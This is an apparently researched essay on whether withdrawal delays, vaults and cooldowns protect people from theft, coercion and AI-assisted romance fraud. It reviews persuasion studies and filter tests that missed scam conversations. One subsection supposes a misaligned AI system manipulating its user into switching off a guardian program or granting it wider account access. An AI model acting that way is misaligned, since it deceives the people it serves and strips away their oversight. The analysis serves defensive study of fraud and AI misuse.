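The delay and the alert both worked, but the owner already knew everything in the alert. The same would be true of a DBS customer who had made a change on a scammer's instructions.

Bishop's remedy lets only a small share of the coins leave the vault in each period. If an owner with 100 bitcoins releases five a week, a thief can take the first five, but the owner then knows that someone has her spending key and can redirect the other 95 to the recovery wallet. A smaller share reduces the loss but makes the owner wait longer to withdraw all her money.

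| Share released each week | Most the thief can take | Time to withdraw all 100 bitcoins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 bitcoins | 1 week |
| 20% | 20 bitcoins | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 5 bitcoins | 20 weeks |
| 1% | 1 bitcoin | 100 weeks |

These figures assume that the owner notices the first theft before the next portion becomes available. More generally, the maximum loss is

L = n × x × V

where V is the amount in the vault, x is the share in each portion, and n is the number of portions that become available before she reacts. If she has scheduled weekly withdrawals of 5% and spends three weeks in hospital, she could lose 15 bitcoins. If she starts all 20 withdrawals on the same day, they all become available together, and dividing the money gains her nothing.

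Swambo and colleagues consider a thief who also has copies of the prepared withdrawals, and so knows the size of each portion. His best plan is to wait until the owner withdraws the largest portion and steal it. He can then start all the remaining withdrawals at once and hope that she can't redirect them in time. If her recovery procedure is fast enough, she loses only the portion he stole first. Equal portions would therefore give him the least to gain by waiting, although each extra portion adds transaction fees and work.

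Bishop later released *On-chain vaults prototype* (2020), software for trying out vaults that divide the coins this way, with a warning that it was not fit for real use.

Small portions work well against theft because the thief exposes himself when he takes the first one, but a romance fraudster can take many without being noticed. If the owner sends him five bitcoins a week for a fake investment, thinking she still has them, she could lose everything in 20 weeks. The portions still give her time to discover the fraud. If her son recognises it after the sixth payment, she has lost 30 bitcoins instead of 100. But how much she loses now depends on how soon someone discovers the deception. Swambo and colleagues state that their design doesn't protect an owner from social engineering, which manipulates people rather than machines.

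### Delays that customers choose

Many people leave their crypto with a company, which can delay withdrawals on its own systems. SwissBorg lets customers choose a delay of 1 to 90 days. According to SwissBorg's *Withdrawal Protection*, even its support staff cannot bypass the delay, and switching it off takes as long as the delay itself, as under the European rule on spending limits. A customer can cancel a pending withdrawal, but if she requests it again, the wait starts over.

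The delay doesn't apply to transfers between SwissBorg customers. The company has verified these recipients' identities, which makes such transfers riskier for a criminal. But a fraudster could still get a victim to pay an accomplice who has an account.

In May 2026, Binance, a large crypto exchange, began letting customers block withdrawals for one to seven days, according to Ada Derana Biz's *Binance Introduces “Withdraw Protection,” a New User-Controlled Security Feature for Asset Protection* (2026). The block begins when the customer turns it on, while SwissBorg's delay begins when someone requests a withdrawal. This difference matters a lot against a patient thief, who can use a stolen Binance login to withdraw the money once the block ends. With SwissBorg, he must make the request and then wait, and during that time the customer can notice and cancel the pending withdrawal. Vaults start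 their delay with the withdrawal for the same reason.

Other delays begin when someone changes an account's login details. The American exchange Binance.US blocks withdrawals for 48 hours after a customer changes a password or has staff reset the second login step, and for 120 hours after a change of email address. A thief who takes over an account often needs to make these changes, and the wait gives the real customer time to complain. The wait does not apply when a deceived customer logs in normally and withdraws the money herself.

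### When the attacker is in the room

SwissBorg promotes its delay mainly as protection against "wrench attacks", robberies in which someone threatens or hurts a crypto holder until the holder hands over the money. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 verified cases of physical coercion in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, and kidnapping was the most common method. SwissBorg argues that the delay "removes the attacker's incentive" because a robber can't get the money at once.

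A time lock could deter a robber who knows about the delay, believes nobody can bypass it, and isn't prepared to wait. But he may learn about the delay only after breaking into someone's home. He then has to decide what to do with a victim who can cancel the withdrawal as soon as he leaves.

*The Deadly Race*, a preprint from August 2026, argues that a delay can put the victim in greater danger. Its author summarised the argument in a Bitcoin forum post, *A design bar for coercion-resistant custody*, which an archive attributes only to "user1". Suppose a robber forces a woman to start a seven-day withdrawal of $2 million. If he releases her, she can cancel it within minutes. She may promise not to, or say that she has given him every key, but she can't prove it. She could prove that she has a key by using it, but she can't prove that she has no other copy. The robber therefore has a reason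 to hold her for a week or kill her.

In simplified form, killing her pays if

q × V > C

where V is the value of the money, C is what the killing would cost him, including the added risk of punishment, and q is how much her death would reduce the chance that someone cancels the withdrawal. If only she can cancel, q is close to 1. If a company in another country can cancel too, and would do so whether she is alive or dead, q is close to 0 and he has nothing to gain by killing her.

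On this argument, a longer delay doesn't make the holder safer if only she can cancel. Someone beyond the attacker's reach must be able to cancel instead. User1 calls a co-signer in the same house "a second victim". The proposed rule for designers is that an attacker should have either no workable way to get the money or one that the holder can't undo, but never a way that is merely slower than hers. Vaults with a distant rescuer can meet this rule. So can shared wallets in which a remote person or company must approve each payment, although the holder then gives up sole control of the money.

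SwissBorg's delay doesn't clearly meet the rule. Its instructions describe how the customer can cancel a withdrawal, but not how a relative or the police could have one stopped. If the company would freeze the account when a worried husband calls, the customer is safer than those instructions suggest, especially if the robber knows it would.

The argument is about what happens once an attack has begun, while SwissBorg's claim is about preventing attacks, so both could be right. If delays prevented half of all kidnappings but doubled the share that ended in death, the number of deaths would stay the same, but nobody has measured either effect.

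The preprint includes data from a public registry of 352 physical attacks as of 14 August 2026. Its author warns that the figures are only directional, because the registry depends on media reports and is biased towards attacks that victims survive. The share of attacks that ended in death is a minimum rather than an estimate. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its author asks readers to check the case classifications before relying on the numbers. The forum summary doesn't compare victims who had a delay with victims who didn't, so the case against slow withdrawals rests on reasoning about the attacker's incentives.

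Some designs try to help the victim during the attack. Swambo and colleagues suggest a hidden trigger that sends the coins to a recovery wallet whose keys are kept in several distant places. *Boomerang* (2026) combines a secret distress signal with a withdrawal process of unpredictable length, so a kidnapper can't know how long he would have to hold the victim. Whether the distress signal protects the victim depends on who receives it and what they can do.

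The preprint deals only with physical attacks, but the point about reach also applies to fraud without violence. If only the victim of a romance fraud can cancel the payment, the fraudster can keep persuading her not to. Her daughter, whom he has never spoken to, is much harder for him to influence. Some brokers use trusted contacts for a similar reason.

### A time lock removed before a theft

In April 2026, attackers with months of patience exploited a missing delay to steal from Drift Protocol, a trading platform that ran as software on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of Drift's five-member Security Council could approve a change to the platform's most important settings. The attackers stole about $285 million, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*.

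The attackers prepared for about six months. They posed as a trading firm, deposited more than $1 million of their own money and held working sessions with Drift's contributors in several countries, according to Coinspeaker's *Drift Says $270M Crypto Hack Was a Six-Month North Korean Intelligence Operation*. The Record reported that Drift blamed a group linked to the North Korean state, and that the analysis firm Elliptic also found signs of North Korean involvement. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the theft as an abuse of human trust rather than a break-in to a digital wallet.

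The last stage took ten days:

- 23 March: By this date, at least two council members have unknowingly approved transactions that the attackers can use later.
- 27 March: Drift moves to a new Security Council set-up with no time lock.
- 30 March: The attackers appear to have approvals from two members of the new council, according to Security Affairs' *North Korea–linked hackers drain $285M from Drift in sophisticated attack*.
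- 1 April: They use the approvals to take control of Drift's settings. They make Drift accept a nearly worthless token of their own as security for withdrawals, raise the withdrawal limits, and empty the platform in about 12 minutes.

The attackers loosened two protective settings, the rule on acceptable collateral and the withdrawal limits, before they took the money. TRM Labs concludes that a time lock would have given people time to detect the attack and step in. This is plausible, because a pending request to accept an obscure token and raise the limits should have looked alarming. The council members hadn't understood what they were approving, but a time lock would have given other people a chance to object.

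A delay of a day or two would hardly have hindered attackers who had already spent six months on the attack. It would have helped only if someone had been monitoring pending changes and had the power to stop them. The attackers waited days between collecting the approvals and using them, but this gave no protection because nobody knew what was coming.

TRM Labs doesn't say why Drift removed the time lock or whether the attackers were involved. The attackers had to collect approvals again after the change, which is weak evidence that they hadn't planned it.

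### The Binance theft

The much larger theft from Binance in October 2026 reveals less about delays. Attackers took about $6.3 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes, and Binance's own signing system apparently approved the payments, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. The money came from hot wallets, which exchanges keep online to pay customers quickly. A delay on large payments might have given staff time to react. But *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (Cui, Zhu and Tang, 2026) points out that Binance has disclosed too little about its signing system for anyone to claim that a particular design would have prevented the theft.

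Their own design applies the idea of a vault to an exchange. Small payments go out directly, while large batches must wait, and a separate offline key can redirect the money during the wait. In tests on a private copy of the Bitcoin system, direct payments took one block, the unit in which Bitcoin records transactions, and large batches took seven blocks with the longer of two delays. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so seven blocks would take a little over an hour. That is far shorter than the delays SwissBorg's customers can choose but several times longer than the main phase of the Binance theft.

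An attacker could try to avoid the wait by keeping each batch below the threshold for a large payment. Cui and colleagues therefore also cap the total that a wallet can pay out over a rolling period. Like the low transfer limits at Dutch banks, the cap covers payments too small to trigger the delay. It limits what a thief can take in one period, but a thief who isn't discovered can take more in the next.

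## Can an AI system keep a victim's trust through the delay?

An AI system can probably keep a person's trust for the hours or days that most delays last. In the closest experiment so far, 22 people chatted for a week with an AI system they believed was human, and came to trust it more than the real person they also chatted with. But they weren't risking any money, and nobody warned them during the week, as a bank might during a delay. Criminals already use AI in romance baiting, although in the best-documented cases people still handle the final demand for money.

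### A week of messages

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in fraudsters' methods. The other was an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist.

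Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' playbooks and victims' chats. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI system kept summaries of earlier conversations so it could refer to them, and it sent a friendly message if a participant went quiet when more conversation seemed welcome. Such messages would help an attacker during a delay, because a victim who goes quiet may be having second thoughts.

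After the week, participants reported more overall trust in the AI partner (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be unlikely if they trusted both partners equally). They also felt more emotional trust and a closer connection. Someone about to hand over her savings may care less about warmth than about reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep its promises. Participants rated the AI partner higher on reliability too, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.076).

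The AI partner also got more people to do what it asked, with 46% of participants installing its app and 18% installing the human partner's. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". A few briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them changed their minds. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, people accepted the excuse that it was forgetful.

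Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result may also mean that anyone who knew to look could have found the clues, in which case a well-timed warning might have broken their trust in the AI. The trial didn't test this, because participants were told only at the end.

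### Small numbers and low stakes

The trial's seven days are 42 times as long as the Dutch four-hour wait and more than twice as long as the 72 hours for which British banks can hold a suspicious payment. But the AI partner spent that week building trust before it made its request, which the participant could then carry out immediately. A bank customer facing a delay, by contrast, has already agreed to the request and must stay convinced while the bank sends her notices.

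The researchers also measured trust in each partner only once, after the week ended, so it is unclear whether trust grew day by day or formed mostly on the first evening. A closer test would make participants wait a day before installing the app, warn them during the wait, and randomize whether the AI partner could keep writing to them.

The compliance figures come from only 22 participants, so 46% and 18% are presumably ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. A standard exact test for paired answers would give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different story, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app.

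Of the 32 people who started the main trial, ten dropped out for lack of time or interest. If they all count as refusals, the AI partner's success rate falls from 46% to 31% and the human's from 18% to 13%. A real target who loses interest is also safe. The remaining participants were told to keep chatting, so the trial is weak evidence of whether a victim would keep replying without such instructions.

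The participants also had good reason to think the app was safe, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for a university study doesn't show that someone would send €20,000 to a stranger. Gressel and colleagues point out that their volunteers, most of whom came from a university, were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, who might be easier to deceive. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

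The trial found that an AI system could hold people's trust for a week, which matters more for delays than how it compared with the human partners. The trial doesn't show that AI is better at this than professional fraudsters, because the human partners were not real fraudsters. They had less practice and didn't face the threats of violence that drive many workers in criminal compounds.

### Would software notice?

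A delay gives a guardian program time to read the conversation and warn the user. But when Gressel and colleagues tested three widely available content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, none correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but always because of an innocent remark, such as a joke it classified as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 did flag 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands and 75.6% of those about online shopping fraud.

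The filters failed because they judged messages individually, and a friendly question about someone's day is harmless by itself. They were also general moderation tools, most of them designed to catch abuse. The test conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, whereas during a real delay the victim and the attacker would probably be discussing the payment. A guardian program that reads the whole exchange and has access to details of the pending transfer would have much more evidence. Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across a conversation, such as a quick romance followed by talk of investments.

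### Inside the scam compounds

For the same study, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance baiting in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had been low-level workers, most of them victims of human trafficking. The others included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The interviews show that much of the work is conversation. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% persuaded victims to invest, laundered the money and ran the technology. An AI system might take over the work of the 87%, though that figure comes from a single operation.

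All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they had used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to write to several victims at once. Short video calls with face-swapping software were routine, so a victim who asks for a video call during the delay may be reassured by it.

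No insider described a relationship that AI had run from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that forced labour still cost less than large-scale access to AI models. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as prices fall and police close more compounds.

Another obstacle besides cost was that extracting the money requires improvisation and quick responses to a victim's doubts. Insiders said that senior specialists always took over for this part, since a mistake could waste weeks of work. The researchers expect people to keep handling this stage even after AI takes over the earlier conversations.

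A bank's delay comes in this last stage, after the victim has agreed to pay. In an operation organised this way, a human specialist would have to keep her convinced during the wait, perhaps with AI writing some of the messages. The seven-day trial mostly tested the earlier stage, where criminals are more willing to use AI, so it offers only indirect evidence about how well an AI system would handle a victim whose bank has just warned her.

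### Automation in 2026

One criminal group has since automated more of the process. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service that was very likely run from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging service Telegram, where automated replies alternated with replies from human workers using ChatGPT. Finally, a "mentor", also a person using ChatGPT, pressed each man to make increasingly large payments.

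OpenAI estimates that the group was defrauding hundreds of people a month. This figure comes largely from what the criminals typed into ChatGPT, and the company could not verify it. Even in this group, AI worked independently mostly at the start, and people took over to collect the money, much as the insiders had described.

Other cases look less automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian group, which used ChatGPT to support romance, investment and gambling fraud. The group used it to invent personas, translate conversations and help run the business, according to Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026).

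Criminals have handed more of the work to AI in hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Criminals are evidently willing to leave long tasks to AI once it does them well enough. But hacking into a mail server takes different skills from calming a worried victim, so this doesn't show that AI is ready to take over the last stage of romance baiting.

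AI companies mainly see misuse of their own services. A gang that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers may never appear in their reports, so fully automated fraud could exist without these companies noticing.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that poses as a potential victim and keeps fraudsters talking over long periods so that investigators can study their methods. Fraudsters should be harder to fool than most people because they talk to strangers for a living, but they also want to believe that they have found a victim, just as a lonely person may want to believe in a new friend.

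### How quickly persuasion fades

A delay might still help if the effect of a persuasive conversation wore off before the delay ended. Nobody has measured this for fraud, but several experiments on political opinion measured participants' views again weeks or months later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI was the most persuasive. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, it had moved opinions on British policy by about 13 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained after five to ten months.

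Two earlier experiments had shorter gaps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, measured British opinions again after one month. Another team did the same with American voters who had talked to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election, as David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

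| Source | What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Free Malaysia Today | American voters' preferences | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Donations to charity | about 4.5 months | none detectable |

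These gaps are all much longer than a bank's delay, but they allow a rough estimate for shorter ones. Suppose 39% of the effect remains after 30 days, the middle of the first range, and the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day. The share remaining after t days is then

S(t) = 0.39^(t/30)

If 39% of the effect survives for a month and it fades at a constant rate, more than 99% would remain after four hours and about 91% after 72 hours. The real figure for 72 hours is probably lower, because persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. A constant rate would leave almost nothing after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14%. The figure for 72 hours should be no lower than the 39% for a month, so between 39% and 91% of the effect would probably remain at the end of a 72-hour hold, even if the attacker stayed silent.

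A patient attacker can renew the effect with another conversation whenever the victim's confidence drops, so its fading protects her mainly if something cuts off contact. The British bitcoin investor, for example, recognised the fraud only when the fraudster stopped replying.

### Does persuasion build up?

Repeated contact might not only prevent fading but also make the victim more convinced every day, so that a longer delay would help the attacker. The best test of repeated persuasion so far found little sign of this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly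 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved them by 21. In standard deviations, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, so the covert effect was about a tenth as large.

The small covert effect could mean that the effects of hints don't accumulate. It could also mean that people rarely discussed economic policy with their chatbot, so there were few hints to accumulate. A fraudster doesn't have this problem, because he can bring up the investment himself and ask for the money openly. His situation is closer to the open conversation, repeated many times. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions researchers still need to answer.

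*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which AI could make people less confident in their political views, for up to 21 days, but couldn't make them more confident. If the same applied to fraud, an attacker would find it easier to weaken a victim's trust in her bank's warning than to strengthen a belief she already held. That might be enough, since during a delay the attacker mostly needs to keep her doubts from growing.

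### Political opinion and personal trust

Political experiments are an imperfect guide to fraud because they seem to measure a different kind of influence. AI changes political opinions largely by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

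*Just the Facts* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 12 points when the AI only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, roughly as much as when it was also trying to persuade. The AI was much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because the facts usually support them and they could use the delay to present those facts.

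A romance fraudster who answered every message within a second with 300 words of statistics would soon look suspicious. In the seven-day trial, the AI partner was told to write only 10 to 30 words at a time and waited minutes before replying, so it gave up AI's main advantage in political arguments. It still earned more trust than the human. One participant praised it as a good listener, which suggests that it won trust by paying attention, whereas AI persuades people in politics by giving them information.

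In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Fraud is manipulation by this definition, though many of the claims in the political experiments were also false. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt lied to. A delay gives a victim time to check what she has heard, but she may not suspect that anything needs checking.

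The stakes also differ, and here the political results probably exaggerate the danger. People risk nothing by telling a researcher they have changed their mind about a policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, people could give away some or all of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. An AI system that can obtain 21 pence for a well-known charity can't necessarily obtain someone's savings. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that AI's effects on opinions and behaviour can be uncorrelated, citing their earlier work in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

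Relationships may have the opposite effect. The political experiments paired strangers for a median of 14 minutes or less, and people often give more weight to messages from someone they know. A victim of romance baiting has been talking to the attacker for weeks and looks forward to the next message. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects in experiments have not appeared in real-world politics. One likely reason is that few people choose to spend a quarter of an hour with a political persuader, whereas victims of romance baiting willingly spend hours with the attacker.

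### An AI system acting for itself

The attackers discussed so far are criminals who use AI to make money. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, could also try to get someone to loosen a protective setting, for example by switching off a guardian program or giving the system access to more accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such systems could persuade the people who audit them. Tadepalli describes a scenario in which an AI system that can't yet act in the world alone convinces people to act on its behalf.

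The seven-day trial and the persuasion experiments apply to both kinds of attacker, because they measured what AI systems can do when given a goal, and those abilities would remain if the goal were the system's own. The experiments don't show that an AI system would choose such a goal. In the seven-day trial, researchers supplied the persona, the daily plan and the final request.

The interviews and threat reports are evidence only about criminals. Forced labour may be cheaper than AI for a gang in Myanmar, but a misaligned system does not have that choice. It may also have no human specialist to take over at the end, so it would have to manage the victim's doubts during the delay by itself.

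A misaligned AI system's request might be easier to grant, though. The user loses nothing at the time by switching off a guardian program, so doing it is more like installing an app than sending away savings. The 46% compliance rate is therefore somewhat more relevant to a misaligned AI system than to a thief, although participants thought they were responding to a human and had no reason to see the app as a danger.

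A misaligned assistant might not need to pretend to be human. Its user may already rely on it for advice, and it could tell them that the guardian program keeps blocking useful messages. The experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to this situation, because its participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued for one side. The effect was tiny, which is reassuring about an assistant that only drops hints when a subject comes up. But a single open conversation had about ten times the effect, so the experiment is much less reassuring about an assistant that asks directly.

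## What is a delay worth when waiting costs the attacker almost nothing?

When an attacker can easily wait and stay in touch with the victim, a delay protects mainly by giving someone time to discover the attack. A day may be enough if the victim's daughter asks about her money, but it may be nearly useless if the victim confides only in the fraudster. Nobody has measured how quickly people discover such frauds, so the following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the effects combine. Software developers, many of whom wait several days before installing new releases, provide some real data on discovery.

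### A model with invented numbers

Let D be the length of the delay in hours and h the hourly discovery rate. If h stays constant and discovery always ends the attack, an attacker who stays in contact succeeds with probability

P(stays in contact) = e^(−hD)

where e is about 2.718. If h is 0.02, roughly a 2% chance each hour, the attack survives a 24-hour delay 62% of the time.

An attacker who loses contact also loses the victims who calm down. Suppose a share q of victims made the request in a passing state such as panic, and half of those still in that state recover every t hours. The other victims believe the story and will go ahead without further encouragement. The attacker then succeeds with probability

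P(loses contact) = [q × 2^(−D/t) + (1 − q)] × e^(−hD)

If q is 0.8 and t is two hours, then after four hours a quarter of the panicking victims are still panicking, which is 20% of all victims. Adding the 20% who believe the story gives 40%, and the chance of discovery lowers this to 37%.

| Delay | Attacker who loses contact | Attacker who stays in contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 92% |
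| 24 hours | 12% | 62% |
| 72 hours | 5% | 24% |

A four-hour delay lowers the attacker's success rate by 63 percentage points if the attacker loses contact with the target, but by only 8 points if they stay in contact. After a day, nearly everyone who panicked has calmed down, so a longer delay helps only by allowing more time for the attack to be discovered.

Raising the discovery rate, h, can be as effective as a much longer delay. If h rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the patient attacker's chance of surviving 24 hours falls from 62% to 9%. At the original rate, the bank would need a five-day delay to get the same result. If the fraudster has isolated the victim and h is only 0.002, the bank would need 50 days.

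An average discovery rate can hide the victims who most need help. Suppose half of a bank's customers have a rate of 0.038 and the other half, who are more isolated, have a rate of 0.002, so the average is still 0.02. After five days, the patient attacker succeeds with 40% of customers, rather than the 9% that the average rate would predict, and almost all of the remaining victims are in the isolated half.

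The attacker can lower h by urging secrecy, but every message risks a mistake that the victim or someone else might notice.

### When an hour costs five cents

Waiting also costs the attacker money. If V is the sum he hopes to steal and c is his cost per hour, his expected profit is

profit = P × V − c × D

Suppose keeping a victim engaged costs a human fraudster $5 an hour and an AI system 5 cents. Both stay in contact for 24 hours, with a discovery rate of 0.02.

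| Sum at stake | Expected takings | Profit at $5 an hour | Profit at 5 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $124 | $4 | $123 |
| $2,000 | $1,238 | $1,118 | $1,236 |
| $20,000 | $12,376 | $12,256 | $12,374 |

The cost of waiting mainly protected people with small sums. At $5 an hour, a day's wait makes any theft below $194 unprofitable, but a human fraudster would readily spend $120 on that wait to try to steal $20,000. At 5 cents an hour, the threshold falls to $1.94.

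Even with cheap labour, an attacker can wait only so long before the growing chance of discovery makes the fraud unprofitable. With $20,000 at stake, the human fraudster breaks even at a delay of just under seven days and the AI system at nearly 15, so a hundredfold fall in cost only about doubles the break-even delay. For an isolated victim with a discovery rate of 0.002, the break-even delays are about 33 days for the human and 105 for the AI system.

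The drop to 5 cents is an assumption, and workers in scam compounds said that forced labour was still cheaper than using AI on a large scale. The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest, which may worry a human fraudster more than his wage bill.

### Filing the request early

So far we have assumed that the delay starts when the attacker is ready to take the money, but he can have the victim request the change earlier, while he is still winning her trust.

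Suppose a romance fraudster plans to ask for €20,000 in the sixth week. In the third week, he suggests that his victim raise her transfer limit so they can book a holiday. The new limit applies a day later, almost three weeks before he needs it, so the delay doesn't lengthen his attack. If the victim requests the change B hours before he would have asked for the money anyway, a delay of D hours adds only D − B hours to the attack, or nothing if B is greater than D.

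Filing early has some risks for the attacker. The bank's notices arrive when the victim knows him less well, and she may wonder why a new friend cares about her transfer limit. The higher limit might also expire before he uses it if the bank requires an end date and he can't choose a late one.

A delay on adding new recipients has the same weakness. The victim can add the attacker's account in the third week, send it €20 for a birthday present, and face no wait when making a large payment in the sixth. A delay on each large payment is harder to get round because the victim must state the amount and the account before the wait begins. The bank and the victim's family then have the whole delay to examine the payment before the money leaves.

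### One report can expose many attacks

An attacker who targets many people at once takes a different risk. If one victim discovers the fraud and reports it, investigators may find the others. The discovery rate for each victim then becomes

h(total) = h + (N − 1) × s × h

where N is the number of victims whose delays are running at the same time, and s is the share of discoveries that expose the whole campaign.

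Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 isolated victims, and each attack is discovered at a rate of 0.002 per hour. If the attacks have nothing in common, each has a 95% chance of going undiscovered through a 24-hour delay. If one discovery in 20 leads investigators to all the other attacks, the rate at which any given attack is discovered rises to about 0.1 per hour, and its chance of surviving the delay falls to 9%. Isolating the victims no longer protects the attacker, because the discovery of one attack can save other victims who suspect nothing.

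This depends on the attacks sharing something that investigators can search for, such as a phone number, a script or a receiving account. Human gangs reuse scripts because writing a new one for every victim takes work. An AI system could use a different name, story and writing style for each victim with little extra work, which would push s towards zero. Receiving accounts are probably harder to vary, since someone has to open, buy or steal each one.

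A misaligned AI system trying to get people to switch off their guardian programs wouldn't need receiving accounts. The maker of a guardian program might still notice that unusually many users were turning it off, even if every user had a different reason.

### How quickly people find malicious software

Software is a good place to study shared detection because thousands of developers install the same release. Developers build on packages, which are reusable code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a package developer's login can publish a malicious version, and automatic tools may install it in other projects within minutes.

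Many projects use a dependency cooldown, which means they wait before installing a new release. The comparison with cooling-off delays concerns only the discovery rate, because nobody in this case is loosening a protective setting or talking to a fraudster.

Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's packages, now waits three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security fixes are exempt. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects before this default existed and found that 135 had adopted a wait. When projects set a general delay, they chose seven days 64% of the time.

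Seven days may be popular as much because of a tool's default setting as because of evidence. Warnings from security-checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such tool, zizmor, warns by default about waits shorter than seven days (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*).

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the best data on discovery. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining one has no known removal time.

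A median of 3.1 hours corresponds to a constant discovery rate of about 0.22 per hour, 11 times the 0.02 in the example above. At that rate, only about one release in 200 would last a day. But four of the 41 did, and the one with no known removal time may have too. These five releases came from two attacks, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that the discovery rate falls over time, because people find the obvious attacks within hours and the rest are harder to spot. If so, extending a delay from one day to seven helps less than a constant rate would imply.

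Other samples give less impressive results because they include other kinds of attack. The developer William Woodruff reviewed ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that eight had a window of less than a week, according to Nesbitt. An informal survey of 21 well-known incidents, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, concluded that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11. A wait that long wouldn't have helped against the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which lasted about nine months, or those on event-stream and Codecov, which lasted about two months each.

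Google's threat analysts also report that people often discover malicious open-source packages much faster than traditional attacks on software suppliers. They call the open-source attacks "noisy", as one would expect when detection is shared.

All these samples leave out attacks that nobody has found yet, so they make discovery look faster than it is. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, October 2026) describes a campaign that had been running since August 2023 and had published eight malicious packages, although each may have been online for only part of that time.

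### Will attackers simply wait?

If everyone waits a week before installing a release, people may just discover any malware in it a week later. Cal Paterson makes a related moral objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, arguing that those who wait rely on less careful people to get hacked first.

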